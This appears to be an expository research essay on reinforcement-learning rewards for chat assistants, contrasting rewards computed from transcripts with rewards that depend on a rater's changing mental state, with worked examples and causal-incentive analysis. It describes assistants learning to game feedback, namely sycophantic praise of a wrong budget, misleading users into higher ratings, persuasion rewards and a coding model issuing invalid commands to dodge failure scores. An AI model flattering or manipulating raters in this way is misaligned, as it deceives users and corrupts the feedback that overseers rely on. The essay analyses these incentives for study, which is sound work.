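# Rewards that depend on the transcript and rewards that depend on the rater's changing mental state

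## How conversations are scored in training, and by whom

Companies train conversational AI partly by reinforcement learning. The system writes messages, a person or a program gives them a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring messages more likely. The reward for a conversation can come from the person who took part or from an outsider who reads the transcript later, and the two can score the same conversation differently.

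Suppose a tenant, furious that his landlord has kept his whole deposit, writes to an assistant. The assistant replies that he is clearly in the right and that landlords count on people giving up. The tenant is calmer after this and asks for a letter. The assistant drafts one, and he says it is perfect and presses thumbs-up. The next day, a paid annotator reviews the log using a page of guidelines. She notices that the assistant never asked why the landlord kept the money and that the letter sets no deadline, and she gives the conversation two out of five.

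The record did not change overnight, but the tenant gave his score in a frame of mind that the conversation had helped to produce, and the annotator did not. He is a participant rater, and she is a third-party annotator. His mental state here means anything in him that affects what he says and how he rates, including his beliefs, mood, trust, expectations and preferences.

### Policies, turns and returns

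Training adjusts a policy, which is a rule that takes the conversation so far and produces the assistant's next message. Here the policy is a language model. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, use the standard notation. The user opens with a message x₁, the assistant replies with a₁, the user answers with x₂, and so on. At turn t the policy receives the whole history, s_t = (x₁, a₁, …, x_t), and draws a message a_t. The user's next message is then drawn from a probability distribution P(· | s_t, a_t), which nobody can write down because it describes how a human being will reply. The transcript is the log of both sides' messages.

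Each turn can earn a reward r_t, which may depend on the history, the assistant's message and the user's answer to it. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones counting a little less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and γ is 0.9, the tenant's conversation has a return of 0.9, because the thumbs-up came after the assistant's second message. Users differ and the policy samples its messages at random, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the conversations the policy would produce. Suppose a soothing first message leads to a thumbs-up in 70 of 100 conversations, and a first message that probes for the landlord's reasons does so in 50, with the thumbs-up coming after the second turn in both cases. The soothing opening then has the higher expected return, 0.63 against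 0.45, regardless of how good the letters are.

The thumbs-up came after the letter, though the first message probably contributed to it. Working out which turns deserve the reward is called credit assignment. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing users' emotions, points out that a single score at the end cannot show which turn helped and which hurt. The simplest approach is to credit every turn equally. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, do this when they train a model to ask clarifying questions, attributing one reward for the finished conversation equally to every message in it. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, try several methods, including a finer one called "reward-to-go", which gives each turn its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later turns. In their experiments,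 the choice of score for the whole conversation mattered more than how it was divided between turns. Jiang and colleagues instead fit a second model to logged conversations to predict, for any candidate message, the return that the rest of the conversation would bring.

Under any of these methods, an early message can earn credit for its effect on the person if that effect raises a later score. This can't happen when each reply is scored on its own. Jiang and colleagues note that most of the common tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) score replies this way. The policy writes one reply to a given history and receives a score, and the episode ends without a user having to answer. The scorer is typically a reward model, a program trained to predict human judgements, so the review *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the reward model as the environment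 in which the language model trains.

*MONA* (2025) includes a theorem that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a learner trained for the current step alone, with an overseer's approval standing in for foresight, has no such incentive beyond that step. Such a learner can still win over a rater within the current step, for example by flattering them in a single reply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which scores best for a recommender that looks only one step ahead, even though it makes the user like later recommendations less.

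### When part of the state is hidden

The standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). A simple example outside conversation is a greenhouse controller that decides each morning whether to water a bed of tomatoes. The state is how wet the soil is, and the actions are to water or to wait. A transition rule gives the probability of each level of wetness tomorrow, given today's wetness and action. A reward function adds points for growth and subtracts the cost of the water. "Markov" means that once today's wetness and action are known, how the soil came to be that wet doesn't help predict tomorrow's wetness.

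If the controller has only a camera instead of the moisture probe, it sees the leaves but gets no reading of the soil. Drooping leaves suggest dry soil, but tomatoes also droop in waterlogged soil, so a week of pictures with a record of the waterings is much stronger evidence than one picture. Wetness still drives growth, and watering still changes wetness. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. A good policy has to act on the history, in effect keeping a running estimate of what the agent cannot observe.

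In a conversation, the assistant sees the tenant's messages but not the anger or the trust in the assistant that shape them. Jiang and colleagues treat a conversation as a plain MDP by using the whole history as the state. This is sound, since the distribution P can average over everything the user has not disclosed. But their notation has no separate variable for the user's mental state, which makes it hard even to ask whether a policy changes that state.

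People who train deployed systems know that the user is part of the environment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training of a coding model at the software company Cursor. It counts both the person who directs the model and the computer that runs its commands as part of the production environment, and notes that the computer is much easier to simulate.

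### Where the scores come from

Traditionally, the judgments come from paid annotators, who typically see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one according to written guidelines. Because annotators are expensive, developers use their choices to train a reward model to give the preferred reply a higher score. The reward model then scores the very large number of replies generated during training.

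A reward model can be trained to predict users' reactions instead of annotators' judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three reward models used together at Meta. Two were trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the third was trained to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Users put hearts on about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. In a live test, the model trained with the heaviest weight on predicted hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Optimising too strongly for predicted hearts produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The heart predictor takes only the transcript as input, with up to ten turns of history, but it predicts the reaction of someone who took part in the conversation. To understand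 a scorer that works from the transcript, one therefore also has to know whose judgement it reproduces.

A language model can be prompted to judge conversations instead of being trained on human choices to do so. *EIBench* describes this as common for subjective tasks, where answers can't be quickly checked for correctness.

Users also score conversations, through feedback buttons. Their feedback costs developers nothing, which is one reason for the growing interest in it, according to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The update included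 several changes, and OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already conceded that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

Most users never press a rating button, but their later messages can also serve as feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of the messages, users tried the same request again and included feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were renewed attempts with feedback. Jin and colleagues have the model rewrite the reply that drew the complaint, then train it to prefer the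 rewrite, rather than converting the complaint into a numerical score. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor do turn users' responses into rewards, and can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. Han and colleagues mention other signals a developer could use, including whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day.

The last source of scores is a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. It can write the user's messages and, separately, rate the assistant. Williams and colleagues use simulators for both. Qian and colleagues built eight training environments in which a language model plays the user and fixed rules decide whether the task is done. One of them, PersuadeGym, has no answer to check and explicitly rewards the assistant for changing the simulated user's attitude. Simulators are convenient for research because they can have an explicit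 mental state that the experimenter can inspect, but they are useful only to the extent that they resemble people, and Jiang and colleagues call them difficult to build and validate.

### What "incentive" means

In this literature, "incentive" refers to which policies a reward scores highest, rather than to something that works on a person's motives, as in everyday speech. For example, Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its coding model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A policy that issued an invalid command whenever it was likely to fail the task therefore never received a bad score for failing, and the model learned to do this. The incentive can be identified from the scoring rule alone, without assuming anything about the model's motives. It disappeared when Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures.

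*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) represents a decision problem as a diagram of the agent's decision, the things it affects, and the utility the agent maximises, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, the decision's effect on X by itself changes expected utility. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Because this test uses only the diagram's structure, it shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

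Carroll and colleagues use a wider definition, in which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's standards of evaluation develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. They reasonably include side effects, since these can also do harm. An objective that rewarded only randomness would therefore count if acting at random happened to shift the person's standards. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing kinds of reward. It says there is an incentive to change the person when the best-scoring policies alter the person's mental state *because* doing so raises the score.

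An incentive in this sense implies nothing about intention, and it does not guarantee that a particular training run will produce the policies it favours. Williams and colleagues stress that it was "not a given" that their models would learn to game feedback, even when every simulated user was susceptible. Training started from a model already trained for safety and explored only by random sampling, and the highest-scoring behaviour often directly conflicted with that safety training. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Conversely, a model may flatter or frighten people because of habits it picked up elsewhere, even when its current reward gives it nothing for doing so.

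Some rewards are computed from the transcript by a rule that the policy cannot alter. Others also depend on the rater's mental state, so the same transcript can receive different rewards. The claim to be tested is that changing the rater raises the policy's expected return only when the reward is of the second kind.

Everitt and colleagues analyzed an earlier, related claim using the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts shape the user's opinions, and those opinions shape clicks, so the system has an incentive to change the opinions. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't affect the reward. They add that the predictions must be accurate for the original user and unaffected by any opinions that earlier posts have already changed.

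That condition is harder to meet in a conversation. The recommender's predicted clicks do not depend on anything the user does after seeing the post, but about half of a transcript is the user's replies. When the annotator gave the tenant's conversation two out of five, she could see his calmer second message and his remark that the letter was perfect.

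## A model in which the person's mental state is hidden

The annotator could not tell from the tenant's replies whether the tenant trusted the advice or just wanted to be done with the matter. The model can represent that difference only if it includes a variable, h, for the tenant's mental state.

### The parts of the model

The usual definition of a POMDP comes from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). It extends an MDP with a set of observations and an observation rule, which gives the probability of each observation given the action and the new state it led to. The paper's running example is a robot that can't be sure which corridor it is in.

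In a conversation, the state is a pair (w, h), where w is the task situation (the tenancy agreement, the landlord's reasons and the letter so far) and h is the tenant's mental state. The action is the assistant's message a. After reading it, the tenant moves from h to a new mental state h′ with probability T(h′ | h, a). He then writes his next message x′ with probability O(x′ | h′, a), and this message is the assistant's observation. (Both probabilities also depend on w, omitted here for brevity.) Repeating these steps gives the transcript, τ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …), which does not record the tenant's mental states. h must include whatever the tenant remembers of the conversation, because T, as written, depends on earlier messages only through h.

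Dialogue researchers used this construction well before language models. *Affective Dialogue Management Using Factored POMDPs* (Bui, Zwiers and colleagues, 2010) has a diagram that labels the environment "USER". In one of the paper's examples, a rescue worker has to tell a system where he is in an unsafe tunnel so that it can give him a route out. If the system makes a mistake, such as asking him to confirm the wrong location, he is more likely to become stressed. In this model, the worker always answers correctly when he is unstressed, but not always when he is stressed. The system's message therefore changes the hidden state, which changes what the worker says next. Roboticists have built similar models in which h is a person's trust in a machine.

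### What the assistant can infer

The policy's belief, b(h), is the probability of each mental state given the transcript so far. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic, meaning that a correctly computed belief contains all the information in the history about the current state.

A language model normally reads the whole transcript, which contains the same evidence, without computing such a distribution. Some systems do keep an explicit belief about the user's state. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes one for health counselling. The system also models how each possible action would change the user's state, and it chooses between actions based partly on what they would reveal about that state and partly on how they would change it.

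After each exchange, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

b′(h′) = O(x′ | h′, a) · Σ_h T(h′ | h, a) b(h) / P(x′ | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each mental state after the action, before the observed message is taken into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the mental states that would have made that message likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

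In a tutoring example from Bui and colleagues, a student's mood is either positive or negative, and the agent can comfort the student, encourage the student, or check the student's mood with an emotion recogniser that is right 90% of the time. Suppose the agent gives a positive mood a probability of 0.1 and offers comfort. Comfort turns a negative mood positive with probability 0.3, and a positive mood stays positive with probability 0.8, so the new probability of a positive mood is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35. The agent learns nothing from the student's reaction, because the model makes both readings equally likely after comfort.

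It then checks the person's mood. Moods change on their own with probability 0.1, so the probability of a positive mood just before the reading is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.38. The recogniser's reading is positive. A positive reading has probability 0.9 if the mood is positive and 0.1 if it is negative, so the probability of a positive mood rises to 0.342 / (0.342 + 0.062), or about 0.85.

The belief rose from 0.1 to 0.85 partly because the agent probably cheered the student up and partly because it then found out more. The designers of this example used separate actions for these two effects. In general, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, every action both changes the state and yields information, and the POMDP framework does not distinguish between the two. If an assistant asks the tenant whether he is still angry, it may learn the answer and also remind him that he was angry.

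### Two kinds of reward

The transcript here includes every message but no ratings. If it included the rating, a rule that set the reward to the number of stars would be a function of the transcript, and every reward would count as transcript-dependent.

A transcript-dependent reward has the form R = f(τ), where f is a rule fixed in advance that the policy cannot change. The rule may use material that was settled before the conversation, such as an answer key. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to help write a document, and they score the draft by how much its wording overlaps with a goal document that the model never sees. They write the reward as R(τ), although the same transcript would score differently against a different goal document. This still fits the definition because no message from the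 assistant can change the user's goal in their setup, so the goal belongs in w with the rest of the task.

The allowance is harder to justify when goals can change. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the user's hidden intent changes during the conversation, and the reward compares the assistant's final answer with the answer that the intent calls for. That correct answer is still fixed in advance if a script determines the changes, but not if the assistant can persuade the user to want something easier. The worker in the tunnel can change his goal too, but in Bui and colleagues' model the probability of his new goal, P(g′ | g), depends on his current goal and not on the system's action.

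A state-dependent reward has the form R = g(τ, h), where h is the person's mental state at the end of the conversation. For at least one transcript, g must give different scores to two mental states that could both lie behind it. The tenant's thumbs-up is an example, since a tenant who had typed the same words while still seething might have left the button alone. (A reward can also depend on h at each turn, in which case the same test applies turn by turn.)

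These definitions don't settle which rewards an agent can increase by changing the person, because of how expected reward is calculated in a POMDP. The tutoring agent earns 10 points for comforting a student in a negative mood and loses 10 for comforting one in a positive mood, so its reward depends on h. But the agent has to choose without seeing h. As Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) explain in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, the expected reward of an action is the sum of its rewards in each state, weighted by the belief. If the probability of a negative mood is 0.9, the expected reward for comforting the student is 10 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 8 points. The belief is computed from the transcript, so the expected reward depends on the transcript too.

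The same averaging works for a whole conversation. For any state-dependent reward g, define

f̄(τ) = Σ_h P(h | τ) g(τ, h)

f̄(τ) is the average score g would give over the mental states consistent with the transcript, weighted by P(h | τ). Because the policy chooses its messages from the transcript alone, P(h | τ) for a given transcript depends only on how people start out and how they respond, not on the policy. So f̄ is a fixed function of the transcript, and every policy has the same expected return under f̄ as under g.

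Suppose that of every 100 tenants who would produce this exact transcript, 80 are pleased enough to press thumbs-up and the other 20 are only being polite and don't press it. A program that gives every such transcript a reward of 0.8 doesn't measure anyone's mood, but it gives the policy the same average reward as the tenants would. If soothing the tenants raises the average return from their ratings, it raises the average return from the program by the same amount.

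So the claim that only state-dependent rewards give an incentive to change the person is false if "transcript-dependent" covers every fixed rule applied to the log. A real judge will know the probabilities in f̄ only roughly, which makes its scores less accurate, but they will still vary with the user's state. The claim could hold only for a narrower class of transcript-dependent rewards, and there are two natural ways to restrict the class.

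One option is to ignore the text of the user's turns, so that transcripts differing only in what the user wrote get the same score. The opening request can be an exception, since it comes before any of the policy's output and scoring requires knowing what the user wanted. The tenant's "perfect" then adds nothing to the score. But he still decides how long the conversation lasts, so if the rule adds a point for every turn, the score still depends on his willingness to go on.

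Some scores are instead built directly on what the user says. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a keyword rule that lowers a reply's score if the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction or repeats a preference, and treats the reply more favourably if the user carries on. The system uses the score to update its model of the user. The rule is fixed and has no access to anyone's mental state, so the score is transcript-dependent, but nearly all of its information comes from the user's reaction.

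The other restriction is to score the policy only on user turns that were fixed before training. Besides their rewriting method, Jin and colleagues have a version of their training that does this. They take a logged conversation up to some user message, have the model write several candidate replies, and score each with a reward model that is also given a description of that user's tastes. If the user's past conversations suggest that they like statistics, replies with numbers score higher. The reward model may be given everything the user wrote, but the user was writing to a different assistant, and nobody answers the new reply. A candidate can therefore appeal to the tastes in the description, but it can't change them or anything else about the person before it is scored.

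### Hard cases

A satisfaction survey at the end of a conversation is state-dependent because the person's answers depend on their mental state, which the messages only partly reveal. This is true even if the answers are stored in the same database as the messages.

A reward from a unit test, which runs a piece of code and checks the output, depends about as little on the person's mental state as a reward can. If the developer wrote the test beforehand and it runs only on the assistant's final code, it uses none of the user's text. But if the test is based on the specification as it stood at the end of the conversation, the assistant can get an easier test by persuading the user to drop a difficult requirement.

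It is harder to place a judge that reads the log and estimates how the user felt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, built one for tasks such as persuading people to give to charity. A model they call the teacher reads the dialogue, along with the task goal and any profile of the user. It describes the user's beliefs, desires and intentions in words and adds numbers for receptivity, confidence and emotional tone. The system turns all this into a vector z. For each task there is a target vector z\*, which in the charity task describes a receptive user who intends to donate. Progress measures how far the user has moved from the starting point z₀ in the direction of the target. With the weights left out, it is

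s_t = (z_t − z₀)·(z\* − z₀) / |z\* − z₀|²

If receptivity were the only dimension, a user who started at 0.2 with a target of 1 and had reached 0.4 would have made progress of 0.25. The assistant's reward at each turn is the increase in s, minus a penalty for misjudging the user's current state.

Liu and colleagues freeze the teacher before this stage of training, so two users with the same profile who type the same words get the same z, even if one is persuaded and the other is humouring the assistant. The reward for progress is therefore transcript-dependent by the definition, with the profile and goal fixed in advance. It also explicitly rewards changing what a person believes and wants, or at least what the teacher infers about them. This is the clearest published example here that the form of a reward doesn't determine its incentives.

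Where the transcript ends determines whether a reward for a user's return next week is state-dependent. If the transcript ends with this week's session, the reward is state-dependent, because two people with identical transcripts may leave with different feelings about the assistant. If the transcript covers a month, it includes the return, and the reward is a fixed rule that counts the sessions in it. The user's reasons for returning and the incentive are the same in both cases, so anyone classifying a reward should say what the transcript includes.

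### Where published models put the mental state and the reward

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an emotional-support model that is probably the closest published match to R = g(τ, h). Its simulated user has a hidden state M_t, made up of a point on a two-dimensional map of emotion and a written description of how the user is thinking about the problem. The assistant sees only the dialogue. After the assistant's reply a_t, the simulator works out a change Δ_t and updates the hidden state to M_{t+1} = F(M_t, a_t, Δ_t). It then generates the user's next message from the new state and computes the reward as R(M_t, M_{t+1}). In this formula, the text of the conversation affects the reward only through its effect on the hidden state. The reward is designed this way because the aim is to train an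 assistant that leaves distressed people better off.

Because M_t is explicit, Bo and colleagues can also return the simulated user to an earlier mental state, which is impossible with a person. They can then try another reply and continue the conversation from there to compare the effects.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also give the simulated user a hidden state, but of a different sort. Before each message, their simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply, which the assistant doesn't see. The evaluation includes a first-person thought, a reaction such as "Critique" or "Praise", and a rating from 1 to 5 that can serve as the reward. With z′ for the evaluation, x′ for the next message and c for the conversation so far, their model is

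P(z′, x′ | c) = P(z′ | c) · P(x′ | z′, c)

In this formula, the new evaluation depends on the conversation but not directly on the previous evaluation. If a reply annoys the simulated user, the annoyance carries over to the next turn only if it shows in the messages. By contrast, Bo and colleagues' simulated user carries M_t into the next turn whether or not it shows.

The rating for a given conversation c can vary from one run to the next, but as long as the simulator stays fixed, the average rating is a fixed function of c. On average, then, a reward in the "latent state" behaves like the score of a judge who reads the log. Naous and colleagues also try an outside judge, a language model that reads the same conversation. The "intrinsic" and "external" rewards differ less in this respect than their names suggest, although the intrinsic rating also influences what the simulated user writes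 next. The ratings used to train the simulator also came from an outside reader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which inferred them from what each user typed next in logs of real conversations.

With real users, the two kinds of reward can end up in one formula. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, ran a pilot of a health coach with seven students, who gave star ratings to 280 replies. They model the coaching as a POMDP and give each turn the reward

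R = α·R_user + β·R_tool + γ·R_eng

where γ is a weight here and not the discount factor. R_tool is +1 or −1 according to a checklist, for example whether the coach's code ran and produced a plot with labelled axes. R_eng is a small signal for such things as clarity and speed. R_user is the student's own satisfaction, taken from the stars.

Ozolcer and Bae write that all three parts come from observable quantities and that "we do not assume access to latent state". That is true of the computation, since a star rating is visible once given. But R_user, unlike the tool checklist, depends on the user's mental state, because a student in a better mood might have given the same reply more stars. They also add a bonus in the first turns for reducing uncertainty about the user's type, defined by health literacy and confidence in one's own abilities. Their simulator keeps that type fixed within a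 conversation, so there the coach can earn the bonus by learning about the user but not by changing the user's type.

The weights α and β differ between users. For students with high health literacy, the stars have a weight of 0.3 and the tool checklist 0.5. For those with low health literacy, the stars have a weight of 0.6 and the checklist 0.2. Ozolcer and Bae used the weighted totals to compare policies on logged conversations, not to train a model. Training a model on them would give the stars, which depend on the user's mental state, twice as much weight for students with low health literacy, who are probably the least able to check the coach's advice.

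## Why a reward that depends on the person pays for changing the person

A student in a good mood may give a health coach more stars. It doesn't follow that a coach trained on those stars would earn more by cheering students up. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The score varies with the person's mental state, h.
2. The assistant's messages change h.
3. Training credits a message with score that arrives after the change.
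4. Changing h gains more score than it costs elsewhere.

If all four premises are true, the best-scoring policies change h because doing so raises the score. The fourth premise is almost the conclusion itself. The other three explain how changing a person could raise the score at all, and they are usually easier to check. A developer can see who gives the score, and when, without knowing how much flattery raises it.

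### Correct or praise

Suppose a user asks the assistant what it thinks of her household budget, which counts one month's salary twice. The assistant can correct the mistake or praise the budget. Correcting the mistake has a task quality of 1 and leaves her pleased with probability 0.3. Praising the budget has a task quality of 0 and leaves her pleased with probability 0.8.

She then scores the reply herself. Her score is (1 − v) times the quality, plus v if she is pleased, where v is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much her feelings count. The expected scores are

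correct: (1 − v) × 1 + v × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7v

praise: (1 − v) × 0 + v × 0.8 = 0.8v

At v = 0.7, correcting earns 0.51 and praising earns 0.56, so the best policy praises a budget that is wrong. Praising earns more whenever 0.8v > 1 − 0.7v, or v > 2/3. A fixed evaluator who scores only the quality of the assistant's text gives 1 for the correction and 0 for the praise, however the user feels.

These numbers illustrate the fourth premise. Praise raises the probability that she is pleased by 0.5, which is worth 0.5v, but it gives up the whole score for quality, which is worth 1 − v. At v = 0.7, the gain is 0.35 and the loss is 0.30.

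The example assumes that the participant can judge the quality of the reply even after the assistant has told her that the budget is fine. But she didn't know about the extra salary, or she would have fixed it. Suppose instead that praise convinces her with probability c that the budget is right, and that when convinced she scores the reply's quality as 1. The expected loss from praising falls to (1 − v)(1 − c). If c is 0.5, praising earns more reward whenever v is above 1/2. If c is 1, it does so for any v above zero. Beliefs are part of h, just as moods are, so a user who tries to score only the quality of the help can still reward the assistant for misleading her.

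### What happens when a premise fails

A policy gains no reward by charming a rater who gives five stars to everything, because that rater's score is the same whatever state they are in. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) make the same exception in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they claim that a reinforcement learner may benefit from tampering with its own reward function unless the function already gives the maximum reward everywhere. The policy may still affect the five-star rater a great deal, but it gets no extra reward for doing so.

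A user's mood can also affect the score when the assistant has no influence over that mood. Suppose sunshine adds 0.1 to every score the budgeting user gives. At v = 0.7, correcting then scores 0.61 on a sunny day and praising scores 0.66, so the gap is still 0.05. Over many users, the weather adds noise, and training needs more conversations to detect a gap that small. The weather can also add bias, for example if a company compares ratings of one version of its assistant tested in June with ratings of another tested in November. But the assistant has no incentive to try to change the weather, because no message can do so.

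In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) say an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the agent would benefit from setting the variable and the agent's decision can affect it. An earlier definition required only the benefit, which implied that a chess program has an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns at once, even though the program can't make that happen. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects test results. Illness also keeps students away, but the lecturer has no incentive to control illness because the decision doesn't affect it.

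The weather can still matter to the best policy. Suppose v is 0.7 on rainy days, when the user is touchy, and 0.5 on sunny ones. The policy then scores best by praising her budget if she mentions the rain and correcting it if she mentions the sun. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy adjusts its decision to the variable. The assistant has an incentive to please her on rainy days, but no incentive to change how touchy the weather makes her.

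The argument can also fail because of timing. A service might ask people to rate the assistant at the start of a chat, based on their earlier visits. If training credits that rating to the chat that follows, the messages in that chat come too late to affect it. Training might also credit each reply only with the rating the user gives it immediately. A compliment in the first reply may make her rate the fifth more generously, but training doesn't reward the compliment for that. The compliment can still raise her rating of the first reply, and training rewards that immediate effect, as it would for any learner trained one step at a time.

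The premise about credit doesn't require the model to understand the person. A policy can learn to praise mistaken budgets without representing anyone's feelings. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues remark that competence often comes before comprehension, and they leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to exploit this kind of incentive.

Whether praise gains more reward than it loses varies from person to person. An accountant who sees through the praise might be pleased by it with a probability of only 0.4, in which case praise scores higher than correction only if v is above about 0.91. Someone who takes criticism badly might be pleased with probability 0.1 after a correction and 0.9 after praise, which lowers the threshold to about 0.56. If both use v = 0.7, a policy that can tell them apart scores best by correcting the accountant and praising the other person. A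 test that averages over all users to see whether they reward flattery could miss this difference.

In the most extreme cases, changing the user is the task, so the assistant doesn't have to give up some other task to do it. In PersuadeGym, from Qian and colleagues, the assistant argues against a controversial statement. After each argument, the language model that plays the user returns feedback, its internal reasoning and an updated stance. The exercise ends when the stance reaches "Strongly Disagree", which counts as complete success, or after 20 steps by default.

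### The same argument as a diagram

Part of the argument can be read off a causal diagram. In the budget example, two routes lead from the reply to the participant's score. One runs through the quality of the help and the other through her mental state:

reply → quality → score

reply → mental state → score

Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive concerns routes of the second sort, where an agent affects its utility by way of some variable X. Write D for the decision, U for the total utility (here, the score) and pa for what the agent knows when it decides. Their Definition 17 says that there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*,

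E[U with X as it would be under d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

where both averages are taken under π\*. On the right is the utility the policy actually expects. On the left is a hypothetical: the policy makes its usual decision, but X takes the value it would have had if the decision had been d. Every effect of the decision that bypasses X stays as it was. The definition doesn't say which d to use. Carey and colleagues' earlier version is explicit that some alternative decision must make the two sides differ, in some situation that can actually arise.

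At v = 0.7, the optimal policy is to praise, with an expected score of 0.56. If the user received the same praise but felt as she would have after a correction, the quality would still be 0 and she would be pleased with probability 0.3, so the expected score would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Because the two scores differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on her feelings.

At v = 0.5, the optimal policy is to correct her, with an expected score of 0.65. If she could receive the correction and feel as though she had been praised, the expected score would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The two expected scores differ, so the incentive is present here too, even though under the optimal policy the assistant tells her the truth and usually leaves her displeased. Under Definition 17, the incentive exists if the route through her feelings affects the score, whether or not using that route is worth the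 loss in quality. In this example, there is an instrumental control incentive for every v above zero, but it changes the assistant's choice between correcting and praising only when v is above 2/3.

Theorem 18 in the same paper gives the path test. A diagram with a single decision *admits* the incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision through X to a utility. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect X, so X would have been the same under d anyway, or X can't affect the utility, so its value makes no difference. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive.

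For the other half, suppose there is a path from the decision through X to the utility. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let each later variable on the path, including the utility, copy the one before it. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would be 0. So at least one model with those arrows has the incentive.

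A diagram can admit an incentive that a particular model doesn't have, because the diagram only lists which variables *may* affect which others, while the model also supplies the probabilities and the scoring formula. If v is zero in the budget example and the user judges quality correctly, the diagram can stay the same, with an arrow from her feelings to the score. It still admits the incentive, but this model doesn't have it, because the formula multiplies her feelings by zero. The same is true if both replies please her equally often. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that a diagram can prove that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present.

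The graphical test is therefore most useful for showing that a reward gives no incentive to change the user's feelings. A reward from a fixed evaluator who scores only the assistant's text passes, because no arrow leads from the user's feelings to the score. If the evaluator also reads the user's reply, a path runs from her feelings through her words to the score, and we have to check the numbers again.

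The theorem covers one decision, such as a single reply, but a conversation involves many. Everitt and colleagues note that the choice of a policy can count as the single decision, so D can stand for the entire policy. For a conversation, the diagram must also show the objective that training uses. If training credits each reply only with its own rating, later ratings don't belong among that reply's utilities, even if they matter to the company.

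### Comparing the assistant with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues make their wider definition precise with θ, the person's cognitive state, which is much the same as h. They assume an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. Under it, the person's state would still go through some sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, because people change by themselves. Carroll and colleagues call the probability distribution over these sequences the natural evolution.

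A policy *influences* the person if it makes those probabilities differ from the natural ones, and an incentive for influence exists if every optimal policy influences the person. These definitions do not require the person's state to affect the score.

The two definitions give different answers for the fixed evaluator in the budget example. Suppose the user would be pleased with probability 0.5 if the assistant did nothing. The evaluator gives 1 for correcting and 0 for praising, so the only optimal policy corrects, and her chance of being pleased drops to 0.3. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the evaluator has created an incentive for influence. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, there is no incentive to influence her feelings, because they have no effect on the score. She is less likely to be pleased only as a side effect of being told about the salary.

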